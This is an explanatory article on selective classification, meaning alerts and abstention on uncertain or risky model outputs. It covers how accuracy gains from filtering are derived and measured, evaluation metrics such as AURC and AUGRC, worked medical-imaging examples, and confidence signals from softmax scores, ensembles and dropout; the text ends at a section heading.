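# Alerts on uncertain or risky model outputs, and how much accuracy is gained by filtering them

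## What is an alert on a model's output, and what happens to a flagged case?

An alert is a signal attached to an input or output of a machine-learning model, warning that the output should not be relied on in the normal way. Organizations add alerts because a model otherwise answers every input, including those it will probably get wrong. An organization may show a flagged output with a warning, withhold it, or send it to a person or another model. It uses the other outputs unchanged, and if the alerts fall mostly on wrong outputs, the unflagged outputs are more accurate than the full set. Researchers have studied this arrangement since the 1950s under several names, including the reject option, selective classification and, for language models, abstention.

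### Four outcomes

Suppose a company uses a model to sort 1,000 customer messages into technical problems, billing questions and spam. The model sorts 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, so its accuracy on all cases is 90% and its base error rate is 10%. An alert mechanism marks 200 of the messages. With invented but realistic figures, the messages might divide like this:

| | Retained | Alerted | Total |
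|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 768 | 132 | 900 |
| Wrong | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The mechanism flagged 68 errors and missed 32. The missed errors are the ones that cause harm, because nobody has a reason to check them again. It also flagged 132 correct answers. These are false alarms, and the company must now check or discard those answers.

Coverage is the share of all cases that the company retains, here 80%, and the alert rate is the remaining 20%. Retained accuracy is the share of retained outputs that are correct, here 768 out of 800, or 96%. Many papers instead report the share of retained outputs that are wrong, here 4%, and call it "selective risk". The accuracy gain is retained accuracy minus the original accuracy of 90%, or six percentage points.

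Alert precision is the share of alerted outputs that are wrong. Here it is 68 out of 200, or 34%. Alerts placed at random would have a precision of about 10%, the base error rate, so this mechanism finds errors at more than three times the rate of chance. An alert system can be useful even when most of the outputs it flags are correct, particularly if the underlying model makes few errors.

### The parts of an alert system

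*SUE* (Ficsor and Berend, 2025) uses the sorting task to illustrate how a classifier can abstain. One customer writes, "I was charged twice and now I can't log in." The model assigns 51.2% to billing and 48.4% to technical. Another customer reports only that they can't log in, and the model assigns 92.5% to technical. A third writes only "I cannot enter", which the model splits between spam (51.8%) and technical (47.5%). A weight-loss advertisement gets 98.7% for spam.

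Turning these percentages into alerts requires a confidence score and a threshold. The confidence score ranks outputs from most to least likely to be correct, and the simplest choice is the highest percentage the model gives to any category. The system raises an alert when the score is below the threshold. Any threshold between 52% and 92% would alert on the double charge and on "I cannot enter" and retain the other two messages. Raising the threshold produces more alerts without changing the model.

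*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) defines a selective classifier as a pair (h, g). The function h is the ordinary classifier, and g(x) is 1 when the confidence score k(x) exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The pair returns h(x) when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0. Coverage is the average of g over all cases, and the retained error rate is the error rate of h over the cases where g = 1.

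The score doesn't have to be a true probability. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), points out that it is often enough for the score to rank cases accurately. A model that reports 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time is poorly calibrated, but most of its errors may still get its lowest scores.

The score can also come from outside the model. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a separate filter, which screens inputs before the model processes them, from a dependent one, which reads the model's output. A separate filter works with any model and avoids running it on rejected inputs, but it cannot use the model's own signs that it may be wrong. A third design builds refusal into the model as one more possible output. Language models write their answers a piece at a time, so a system can decide at different points. It can judge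 the prompt alone, which takes little computation but is often uninformative, or wait until the model has generated the complete answer. *Knowing When to Quit*, by Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), proposes a rule that can stop the model partway through an answer that looks unlikely to succeed.

The last part is the action that follows an alert. The system can show the output with a warning, withhold it and show either nothing or a statement that the model does not know, or defer the case to a person or another model. In an example from Pugnana and colleagues, a bank that scores loan applications with a model can send the difficult ones to a banker, or to a more complex model that uses additional and more expensive data. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, train a language model to choose, before attempting a question, whether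 to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

Retained accuracy is 96% whichever action the company takes on the 200 alerted outputs, but the action changes what it gets from the alerts. If it withholds those outputs, it delivers 768 correct answers instead of 900. If it flags them, all 900 correct answers still reach readers, 132 of them with an unnecessary warning, and the benefit depends on whether readers take the warnings seriously. If it defers them, the result depends on who reviews them. The model was right on 132 of the 200 alerted messages, or 66%. A reviewer who gets 190 of them right raises the total to 958 correct out of 1,000, while a tired reviewer who gets 120 right lowers it to 888, which is worse than having no alerts.

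### Three reasons for an alert

Hendrickx and colleagues divide the reasons a model may err into ambiguity and novelty, as does recent work such as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Systems that interact with the public can also raise an alert because the content may be risky, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong.

A case is ambiguous when the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it is given. Sometimes that information is incomplete. The customer with the double charge has both a billing problem and a technical one, and a thousand more training examples of the same kind would not settle which label to use. It helps to get more information about this case by asking the customer or a colleague who can see the account. At other times the information is there but the model is too simple to use it, as when a model that can only draw straight boundaries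 has to separate two categories with a curved border. More data of the same kind does not fix that either. A more flexible model might, but it usually needs more data and computing power, and it may fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

Novelty means that the case is unlike anything in the training data. For example, the company may have started receiving messages about a product it launched last week. Hendrickx and colleagues also list broken sensors, gradual change in the world, and inputs deliberately built to mislead the model. New training examples help with novelty once someone has collected and labeled them, but a broken sensor needs repair, and a deliberate attack should go to whoever handles security.

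Detecting novel inputs also requires a different kind of score. Many common classifiers learn only the border between categories, not which inputs are usual, so the highest percentage can stay high for a message unlike anything in the training set. An alert system that relies on that percentage alone may catch ambiguous messages but miss unfamiliar ones.

A risky output may be correct. Accurate instructions for making a poison are dangerous because they are accurate, and deferring the request to a stronger model would only produce better instructions. It makes more sense to withhold the output or pass it to someone with the authority to decide whether to release it. In the table above, such an alert falls among the correct-but-alerted cases and looks like a false alarm, so retained accuracy is the wrong measure of success for alerts about harm. The same method can still be used for both kinds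 of alert. Davidov and colleagues, for example, test their stopping rule on both mathematics problems and the avoidance of toxic text.

### From bank checks to language models

The idea began with machines for reading business documents. The two founding papers, both by the engineer C. K. Chow, are reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala. In 1957 Chow was at the Burroughs Corporation, working on the recognition of numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and similar papers. A read head turned each printed character into an electrical signal, and the system chose the character whose expected signal matched it best. Worn print and electrical noise could make two characters match almost equally well, so Chow described a safeguard in which the system rejects a character whenever the second-best match exceeds a fixed fraction of the best. The ratio of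 the two matches serves as a confidence score, and the fixed fraction is its threshold. Chow also observed that some errors are more serious than others, since reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, and he derived the best rule for any given weighting of the errors.

By 1970 Chow was at IBM and studying the tradeoff between errors and rejections. The best rule rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer cases. Rejected items went to a second scan or to manual inspection. Chow warned that the trade is "seldom one for one", because every rejection rule also rejects some characters that the machine would have read correctly, like the 132 false alarms in the example.

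Chow's analysis assumed that the relevant probabilities were known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve with only a finite sample of labeled examples, and gave the risk-coverage trade-off its name. They focused on an idealized setting where one of the candidate rules is always right. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples and refuses any new case on which those candidates disagree, so every answer it gives is correct. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the bound on the share of refused cases shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. For an infinite family, even a simple one such as linear classifiers, guaranteeing zero error can force the system to refuse every case.

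Geifman and El-Yaniv brought deep neural networks into this literature with *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They took trained image classifiers, used the highest class score as the confidence score, and chose the threshold on a labeled sample. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, one network's error rate fell from about 6.5% on all images to 0.9% on the 79% of test images it retained. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Their motivating example was a car that detects a situation it cannot handle and alerts the driver to take over.

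A filter can remove a language model's answer, but the model can also decline in words. Language models do not yet decline reliably. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent large evaluations in which they abstained poorly on many kinds of unanswerable question, and notes that further training on other tasks can weaken the ability to abstain. Yang and colleagues likewise find that models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt questions they cannot solve.

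### Why retained accuracy means little without coverage

Anyone with a reasonably good confidence score can discard more cases to raise accuracy on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that a system can trivially reach zero error by rejecting every input. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's report of 99% accuracy after filtering without knowing how many cases were left.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two imaginary models to illustrate how accuracy figures can mislead. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of 1,000 questions, the first gives about 50 correct answers and almost no wrong ones, and the second gives 720 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. A user who most wants to avoid errors might prefer the first model, but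 a user who needs answers would not. These figures don't show which model is better at separating its good answers from its bad ones, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Measuring that requires comparing the models at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

Davidov and colleagues tested their abstention rule on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems. A model from the Qwen2.5 family solved 43% of the problems when it answered all of them. When the rule made it abstain on nine out of ten, it solved 91% of those it answered. Per 1,000 problems, that means 91 correct answers instead of 430. Cruder methods can achieve most of this rise in accuracy. When the model also answered only 10% of the problems, the best alternative they tested reached 75%, 16 points below their rule.

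## How is the accuracy gain from filtering measured?

The accuracy gain from a filter depends on the model's base error rate, the share of outputs that get an alert, and the share of those alerts that are for wrong outputs. A reader can use all three to recompute a published gain, or just the first two to calculate the largest gain possible at that alert rate.

### Deriving the gain

Call the base error rate e, the alert rate w and the alert precision p. Before filtering, wrong outputs make up a share e of the total. The filter removes a share w of all outputs, and a fraction p of what it removes is wrong, so the errors it removes make up wp of the total. That leaves e − wp in errors, among retained outputs that make up 1 − w. The retained error rate is therefore

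(e − wp) / (1 − w)

The gain is e minus this quantity. Over the common denominator 1 − w, the numerator is e − ew − e + wp, which simplifies to

gain = w(p − e) / (1 − w)

For the company that sorts customer messages, e is 0.10, w is 0.20 and p is 0.34. The formula gives 0.20 × 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.06, the same six-point gain found by counting the messages.

Filtering raises the accuracy of the retained outputs only if the alert precision p (the share of alerted outputs that are wrong) is higher than the error rate e across all outputs. If p equals e, accuracy stays the same, however many outputs the filter discards. If p is lower than e, accuracy falls. For example, filtering with an alert precision of 12% raises accuracy for a model that errs on 2% of cases and lowers it for one that errs on 20%.

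The factor w/(1 − w) is the number of outputs withheld for each one retained. Under heavy filtering, it turns small differences in alert precision into large differences in accuracy. In the OlympiadBench test by Davidov and colleagues, the model got 57% of the problems wrong and the rule withheld nine answers for each one it kept. Filtering raised accuracy by 48 points, which corresponds to an alert precision of about 62%, only five points above the base error rate. A perfect filter could not have exceeded 63%, because 90% of the answers were withheld and only 57% were wrong. The best competing method had a retained accuracy 16 points lower, although its alert precision was less than two points lower.

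The same gain can be written in terms of what happens to wrong and correct outputs separately. Let s be the share of errors that the filter catches and f the share of correct outputs that it falsely alerts. The alert rate is then es + (1 − e)f, and the errors removed, wp, are simply es. Substituting both gives

gain = e(1 − e)(s − f) / (1 − w)

The message filter caught 68% of the errors and raised false alerts on 132 of the 900 correct answers, or 14.7%. The accuracy gain is therefore 0.09 × 0.533 / 0.80, which is again six percentage points.

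Suppose the company replaces its model with a better one that errs on 1% of messages, and the filter still catches 68% of errors and falsely alerts on 14.7% of correct answers. The accuracy gain drops from 6 percentage points to about 0.6, and alert precision drops from 34% to under 5%. Yet filtering still cuts the error rate by 62%, compared with 60% for the old model. A gain in percentage points and a relative reduction in errors can give very different impressions of the same filter, so a report should state the base error rate alongside either figure.

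### A worked case: brain-tumour scans

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) gives all the counts that the formula needs. Alshamlan fine-tuned a medical model that handles both images and text, and tested it on 1,000 MRI images, each showing one of three tumour types or no tumour. The filter withheld an image if the model's highest class probability was below 0.6 or if the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread over the classes, was above 1.0.

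The model classified 966 of the 1,000 images correctly, so e is 3.4%. The filter withheld 18 images, of which 12 were misclassified, so w is 1.8% and p is 66.7%. Of the 982 retained images, 960 were classified correctly, or 97.76%. The table compares this result with two other ways of withholding 18 images.

| Filter | Errors withheld | Errors retained | Retained error rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
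| Random, on average | 0.6 | 33.4 | 3.40% | 0 |
| The study's rule | 12 | 22 | 2.24% | 1.16 points |
| Perfect | 18 | 16 | 1.63% | 1.77 points |

The rule achieved 65.5% of the accuracy gain possible at that coverage. It caught 35% of the errors and raised false alerts on only 6 of the 966 correct answers.

Most of these figures are imprecise because only 18 images were withheld. The 95% interval is 44% to 84% for alert precision and 42% to 88% for the share of the possible gain. The interval for the retained error rate, 1.5% to 3.4%, overlaps the interval for the base error rate, 2.4% to 4.7%. Because both rates come from largely the same images, this overlap does not mean the filter failed. A more direct test is to check whether errors were concentrated among the withheld images. Alshamlan finds a concentration that would almost never occur by chance, provided that the images are independent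 of one another.

That condition is one of several acknowledged weak points in the study. The images carry no patient identifiers, so several may come from one person. Nobody recorded which data were used to choose the thresholds. If they were chosen on the test images, the result is too favorable by an unknown amount. The model's probabilities for each image were also not saved, so results are available for only one threshold setting. The study is stronger evidence that the filter separated errors from correct answers in this one run than it is that a hospital could expect the same gain.

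The counts had to be worked out from three summary figures in the surviving records: 96.6% accuracy before filtering, 96.0% after filtering, and 1.8% withheld. The 96.0% must count withheld images as not correct and divide by all 1,000 images. If it described only the 982 retained images, about 23 correct answers would have to be among the 18 withheld. The same filter therefore shows a loss of 0.6 points over all 1,000 images and a gain of 1.16 points over the 982 retained.

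An overall error rate also counts all mistakes equally. In 33 of its 34 errors, the model confused one tumour type with another, and in the other it missed a tumour entirely. Without the predictions for each image, readers cannot tell whether the filter caught the missed tumour.

### Baselines for a fair comparison

A fair report compares the filter with the unfiltered model, random filtering, perfect filtering, a trivial filter, and a rival method at the same coverage.

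The unfiltered model's error rate is the baseline for measuring the gain from a filter. That gain can also be compared with the gain from using a better model. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested several image classifiers with filters. On CIFAR-10, a single network classified 82% of images correctly, and a filter that kept 97% of the images raised accuracy to 83% on those it kept. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of separately trained networks, reached 86% without a filter.

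Random filtering leaves the error rate unchanged, on average, at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this constant error rate as its baseline. A filter can do worse than random if it removes mostly correct outputs. Alshamlan overlooked this in an earlier version of the MRI study, treating the error rate under random filtering as the highest that retained outputs could have, and later corrected the figure.

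The largest possible gain is that of a perfect filter. If the alert rate w is no higher than the base error rate e, every alert can land on an error, so p is 1 and the largest gain is w(1 − e)/(1 − w). At higher alert rates, a perfect filter removes every error, so the largest gain is e. The message filter withheld 20% of outputs from a model that erred on 10%, so perfect filtering would have gained ten percentage points. The actual gain was six points, or 60% of that. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains why real filters fall short, with reasons that include noisy labels and mistakes in the ranking.

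The bound cannot distinguish between filters once retained accuracy reaches 100%. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) describes two such filters, one of which withholds only errors while the other also withholds some correct answers. Classification quality captures this difference because it is the share of all cases that are either correct and retained or wrong and withheld. According to *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), a filtered system with a quality of 90% makes as many correct decisions as an unfiltered model with 90% accuracy, so the measure can be used to compare systems with different coverage.

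A filter can raise retained accuracy but lower classification quality. The MRI filter made 960 + 12 correct decisions out of 1,000, so its quality is 97.2%, slightly above the unfiltered accuracy of 96.6%. The message filter made 768 + 68, or 83.6%, well below the unfiltered 90%. In general, filtering changes the share of correct decisions by w(2p − 1), which is positive only if more than half of the alerts are right. Classification quality gives false alarms and missed errors equal weight, while retained accuracy gives false alarms no weight. Few organizations would want either weighting, which is a good reason to publish the four counts and let readers apply their own.

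A trivial filter is a rule that anyone could write without estimating uncertainty, such as an alert on every message shorter than five words. If such a filter produces the same gain as an elaborate confidence score, the score may measure little more than length. The same comparison matters in medical studies. In *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, the system was more accurate on cases it marked "certain" than on those it marked "uncertain". This signal is less valuable if a plain rule, such as one based on lesion size, would sort the cases equally well.

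Methods need to be compared at the same coverage because any single score over all questions implicitly assigns a value to abstaining. Of the two imaginary models from Zhang and colleagues, the cautious one answers 5% of questions at 99% accuracy and the other answers 80% at 90%. The cautious model gets fewer of all questions wrong (0.05% versus 8%) but also fewer right (4.95% versus 72%), so which model ranks higher depends on the score. Counting only wrong answers treats an abstention as equal to a correct answer, so a model can improve its score by abstaining at random. Counting only correct answers treats an abstention as equal to an error, and subtracting wrong answers from correct ones values it halfway between the two.

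Researchers match coverage between methods by moving the threshold of whichever method is adjustable. At 5% coverage, a test of 1,000 questions leaves 50 answers, so a single error changes retained accuracy by two percentage points, and a small lead is very weak evidence that one method is better.

Two filters that run on the same model at the same coverage have the same e and w, so the one with the higher alert precision has the larger gain. If one method also changes the model's answers, as training a model to abstain usually does, a lower error rate on retained cases may come from better answers as well as better abstention. Researchers can also fix an acceptable error rate and report how many cases each method retains, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does.

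### Scores for the whole curve

Results at one coverage may not hold at another, so researchers often vary the threshold over its full range and summarize the resulting risk-coverage curve in one number. They use several such summary numbers, which can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose systems A and B each answer ten questions and get seven right. The table starts with each system's most confident answer and adds the others in order of decreasing confidence. System A's wrong answers are in positions 1, 9 and 10, and system B's are in positions 5, 7 and 8.

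| Answers retained | A: errors | A: retained error rate | B: errors | B: retained error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 2 | 22% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 3 | 30% |

The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines it for a finite test set as the average of the retained error rates down the column. A lower AURC is better, and A scores 0.324 while B scores 0.166. Random filtering would score 0.30, the base error rate, so by this measure A's confidence scores are worse than random. But when A withholds two answers, both are errors, so no filter could do better at that coverage.

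Even perfect filtering does not bring AURC to zero, because the answers kept at coverage near 100% must include errors. With three errors in ten answers, the lowest possible value is 0.065. Excess AURC subtracts that minimum, leaving 0.259 for A and 0.101 for B. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses excess AURC to evaluate filters for false statements by language models. Because raw values depend on the dataset and the model, *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) also describes a rescaled version, in which random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. On this scale, B scores 0.57 and A scores −0.10. These scores are the whole-curve counterpart of the 65.5% in the MRI study.

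AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for failures measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct one has the higher confidence. Each system has 21 such pairs, with the right order in 14 of them, so both score 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. The measure does not depend on how many errors the model makes, so a poor model can get an excellent score if its many errors are easy to spot.

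It can also hide many false alarms when errors are rare. For example, if a model errs on 1% of cases, a filter that catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 10% of correct outputs produces about 12 false alarms for every error it catches. For rare errors, Weiss and Tonella (2022) recommend average precision instead in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*. This is the share of alerts that are real errors, averaged over all thresholds and weighted by how many additional errors each threshold catches.

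### The argument over confident errors

A and B rank their answers equally well by pair counting, but A's AURC is almost twice as high because of its single confident error. When A keeps only its most confident answer, that error makes the error rate 100%. It then adds a half, a third, a quarter and so on to the error rates as A keeps more answers. In a list of ten, an error in last place adds only a tenth, once, so an error in first place counts 29 times as much.

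Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived these weights for large datasets in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. AURC equals the error rate with each error weighted by −ln(1 − q), where q is the share of outputs with lower confidence. An error at the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one in the top 1% has at least 4.6. The weights average to one, so AURC gives more weight to confident mistakes and less to unconfident ones than the ordinary error rate does.

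When a model is accurate, a single error ranked as its most confident output can account for most of the AURC. With 34 errors in 1,000 outputs, as in the MRI study, perfect filtering would have an AURC of about 0.0006. Moving one of those errors to the top of the confidence ranking would add about 0.0075, more than ten times as much.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a defect. They think a summary score should improve whenever the model's accuracy or its confidence ranking improves and the other stays the same. Neither AURC nor excess AURC meets that requirement, and excess AURC also fails to remove the influence of the model's accuracy as intended. A third system, C, illustrates the problem. It gets four of ten answers wrong, in positions 4, 6, 7 and 8.

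| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC for failures (higher is better) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.166 | 0.256 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.101 | 0.143 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.190 |

C makes more errors than A and ranks them less well, but it has the better AURC.

The last row shows the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which Traub and colleagues propose as an alternative. It divides the retained errors by the total number of outputs, including the withheld ones. For A, the ten values are 0.1 eight times, then 0.2 and 0.3. Their average, 0.13, is the average rate of undetected errors across the range of thresholds. An error's weight now falls by the same amount with each position, so an error in first place counts ten times as much as one in tenth place.

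In a large test set, AUGRC follows directly from accuracy a and the AUROC for failures:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The second term is what remains with a perfect ranking, and the first is the cost of ranking mistakes. Together they equal half the probability that, of two outputs drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. (For A and B the formula gives 0.115. The average over ten steps is slightly higher because the list is so short.)

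Traub and colleagues also found the problem in real data. They compared two ways of scoring confidence on CIFAR-10. One was paired with a more accurate classifier and ranked predictions better, but the other had the better AURC. The first method's classifier made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones raised its AURC. The confident errors of both methods included images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so labeling mistakes may worsen a method's AURC.

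They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets with each measure. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable across 500 resamplings of the test data, so the changes came from the measure and not from chance. This is good evidence that the choice of measure matters in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. That depends on how someone will use the filter. A laboratory that plans to keep only the tenth of its results with the highest confidence has good reason to worry about an error among them. A company that withholds 5% of outputs has little reason to care how the system would perform if it withheld 95%, yet AURC gives full weight to performance in that range.

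For a system already in use, the error rate at the planned coverage is more informative than any area measure. A and B have the same AUGRC, but with eight answers retained, A has one error and B has three. With four retained, A still has one error and B has none. Traub and colleagues likewise reserve area measures for developing and comparing methods, and suggest excluding irrelevant coverage levels from the area.

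AURC is still widely used, but readers need to know the value for random filtering to interpret it. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports an AURC of 0.0662 as a sign that filtering works. The model's accuracy on all cases was 93.33%, so random filtering would score almost the same, about 0.0667. The study also reports at least 95% accuracy on the 70% of cases where the model was most confident. A few errors among the most confident predictions could explain both results, but the AURC alone is hardly any evidence that the filter is useful.

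Details of the calculation matter when differences are this small. If several outputs share the same confidence score, their order is arbitrary, and a lucky order lowers AURC. *ShiftGuard* (2026) therefore averages over all orders within a tied group. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained and tested its model on five splits of the data, and warns that pooling the five sets of predictions can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five values. Confidence is adjusted differently in each split, so a score of 0.9 in one may not mean the same in another.

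Results at a single threshold are not enough to calculate any of these summaries. The counts in the MRI study are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.351 (worse than chance) to 0.996 (nearly perfect).

### One score for accuracy and coverage

Weiss and Tonella approach the problem as software engineers. They call the filter a supervisor, which blocks doubtful predictions and starts a safe fallback, such as stopping a self-driving car at the roadside. The accuracy of a blocked prediction has no effect on what the car does, so they argue for judging model and supervisor together. Their S₁-score is the harmonic mean of retained accuracy A and coverage C:

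S₁ = 2AC / (A + C)

S₁ is a harmonic mean, which is low if either of its parts is low, so a system cannot score well by answering almost nothing. In Weiss and Tonella's CIFAR-10 test, a lenient threshold gave 83% accuracy at 97% coverage, for an S₁ of 0.90. A strict threshold raised accuracy to 90%, but coverage fell to 80% and S₁ to 0.85.

The unfiltered network, with 82% accuracy and full coverage, would also score 0.90. In the MRI study, S₁ would fall slightly, from 0.983 without the filter to 0.980 with it. A point of coverage and a point of accuracy count about equally in S₁, but most people who install a filter do so because they consider an error worse than an unanswered case. The score is therefore better for comparing supervisors than for deciding whether to use one. To keep such comparisons fair, Weiss and Tonella set every supervisor's threshold to allow the same false-alarm rate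 on a separate dataset.

A more general version has an adjustable weight β:

S_β = (1 + β²)AC / (β²A + C)

Values of β below 1 give more weight to accuracy. With β at 0.5, the strict CIFAR-10 threshold scores 0.88, and both the lenient threshold and the unfiltered network score about 0.85. The change in β alone changed the order, so developers should choose β before they see the results, based on how serious an error would be in the actual application.

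### Rare classes

The examples so far count errors equally across classes, which becomes misleading when one class is rare. Suppose one scan in a hundred shows a tumour. A program that reports "no tumour" every time is 99% accurate. A filter that withheld exactly the scans with tumours would raise accuracy on the retained scans to 100%, although the program would still detect nothing. This arrangement would work well if a radiologist read the withheld scans, but if nobody did, every tumour would be missed.

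Alshamlan found a real case in another part of the same brain-imaging project, where a different model had to tell high-grade from low-grade tumours. It was right on 74.0% of 1,032 test images, but 820 of those showed high-grade tumours, so answering "high-grade" every time would have been right on 79.5%. The model recognized 91% of the high-grade images and only 9% of the low-grade ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two figures, was 49.9%, no better than random guessing. Images from one patient may have been in both the training and the test data, so the model could do even worse on new patients.

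Filtering can raise overall accuracy while leaving most of a system's weakness in place. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a filter on images of the digestive tract under a shift in image resolution. Keeping only the least uncertain quarter of cases raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from healthy cases, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. Accuracy on abnormal cases rose from 46.1% to 61.1%, so the system still missed almost four in ten of those it kept. The study concludes that the filter identifies clearly normal cases well and that experts must review the other three quarters of cases, which contain most of the abnormal ones.

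A doctor could not have learned any of this from a retained accuracy of 85.2%. When a class is rare or dangerous, a report also needs to give the retained error rate for each class and the share of each class that the filter withheld. AUGRC can also address this concern, because it works with measures of error other than a simple count of right and wrong.

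## Which signals show that a classifier's prediction may be wrong?

A classifier with fixed labels usually gives a probability for each label, and an alert system can compute a confidence score from those probabilities alone. The system can also compare the predictions of several models, measure how far the input is from the training data, or use a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes. Models that write free text allow other signals, such as whether repeated answers agree in meaning. Some signals need more computation than others, and each misses some kinds of error.

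### The model's own output

A neural network first computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function then raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Developers commonly turn these into a single confidence score by taking the highest probability, the margin between the two highest, or the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

The three can disagree. The table compares the customer who was charged twice with an invented message that says only "Please help".

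| Message | Billing | Technical | Spam | Highest | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge | 51.2% | 48.4% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 2.8 points | 0.72 |
| "Please help" | 24% | 52% | 24% | 52% | 28 points | 1.03 |

The highest probability is almost the same for both messages. The double charge is much more doubtful by margin because two labels are nearly tied, while "Please help" is more doubtful by entropy because its probability is spread over all three labels (the maximum entropy for three classes is 1.10). With only two classes, all three scores put cases in the same order.

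These scores need no extra training or extra runs of the model. They miss errors that the model makes with high confidence, and such errors are common. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The highest probability was above 70% in 75% of the network's wrong predictions, and above 80% in 63% of them.

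Xiao and colleagues conclude that the classifier's probabilities are unreliable as confidence scores. Their evidence is weaker for an alert system, which mainly needs to rank cases by how likely they are to be wrong. If most correct predictions had probabilities above 99%, flagging predictions below 99% would still catch many of the errors. Rescaling the probabilities to match observed accuracy leaves the ranking almost unchanged.

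### Disagreement among models or noisy passes

Training starts from random numbers, so two networks with the same design and the same data end up slightly different. A deep ensemble consists of several such networks, all run on each input. The average of their probabilities gives the prediction and a confidence score. Another score, the variation ratio, is the share of networks whose top choice differs from the ensemble's. If two of five networks choose "technical" for a message that the ensemble labels "billing", the variation ratio is 0.4.

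Treating disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of possible error resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy of refusing any case on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. But an ensemble contains only a few candidates, and there is no guarantee that one of them is always right.

Averaging the predictions of several networks can also hide why a prediction is uncertain. Suppose two networks both give a message 50% for billing and 50% for technical. For another message, one network gives 100% to billing and the other gives 100% to technical. The average is the same for both messages, but the first message is ambiguous, while the networks disagree on the second because they learned different things, a difference that more training data might remove. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the average minus the average of the separate entropies, distinguishes the two cases. It is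 0 for the first message and 0.69 for the second.

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as one network. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training. Many networks already use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. If dropout is left on during prediction, each pass gives a slightly different result, and a wide spread among the results suggests that the prediction may be wrong.

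Repeated passes don't always improve much on a single pass. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) used 100 passes per image on CIFAR-10. When they kept the 90% of images with the most confident predictions, the error rate on those images was 2.92%, compared with 2.89% when they measured confidence by the highest probability from a single ordinary pass. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 passes, or 20 networks in an ensemble, usually give results close to those from many more.

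Disagreement among networks cannot reveal an error that they all share. Networks trained on the same data can learn the same labeling mistakes and misleading patterns, so they may agree on a wrong prediction.

### Distance from the training data

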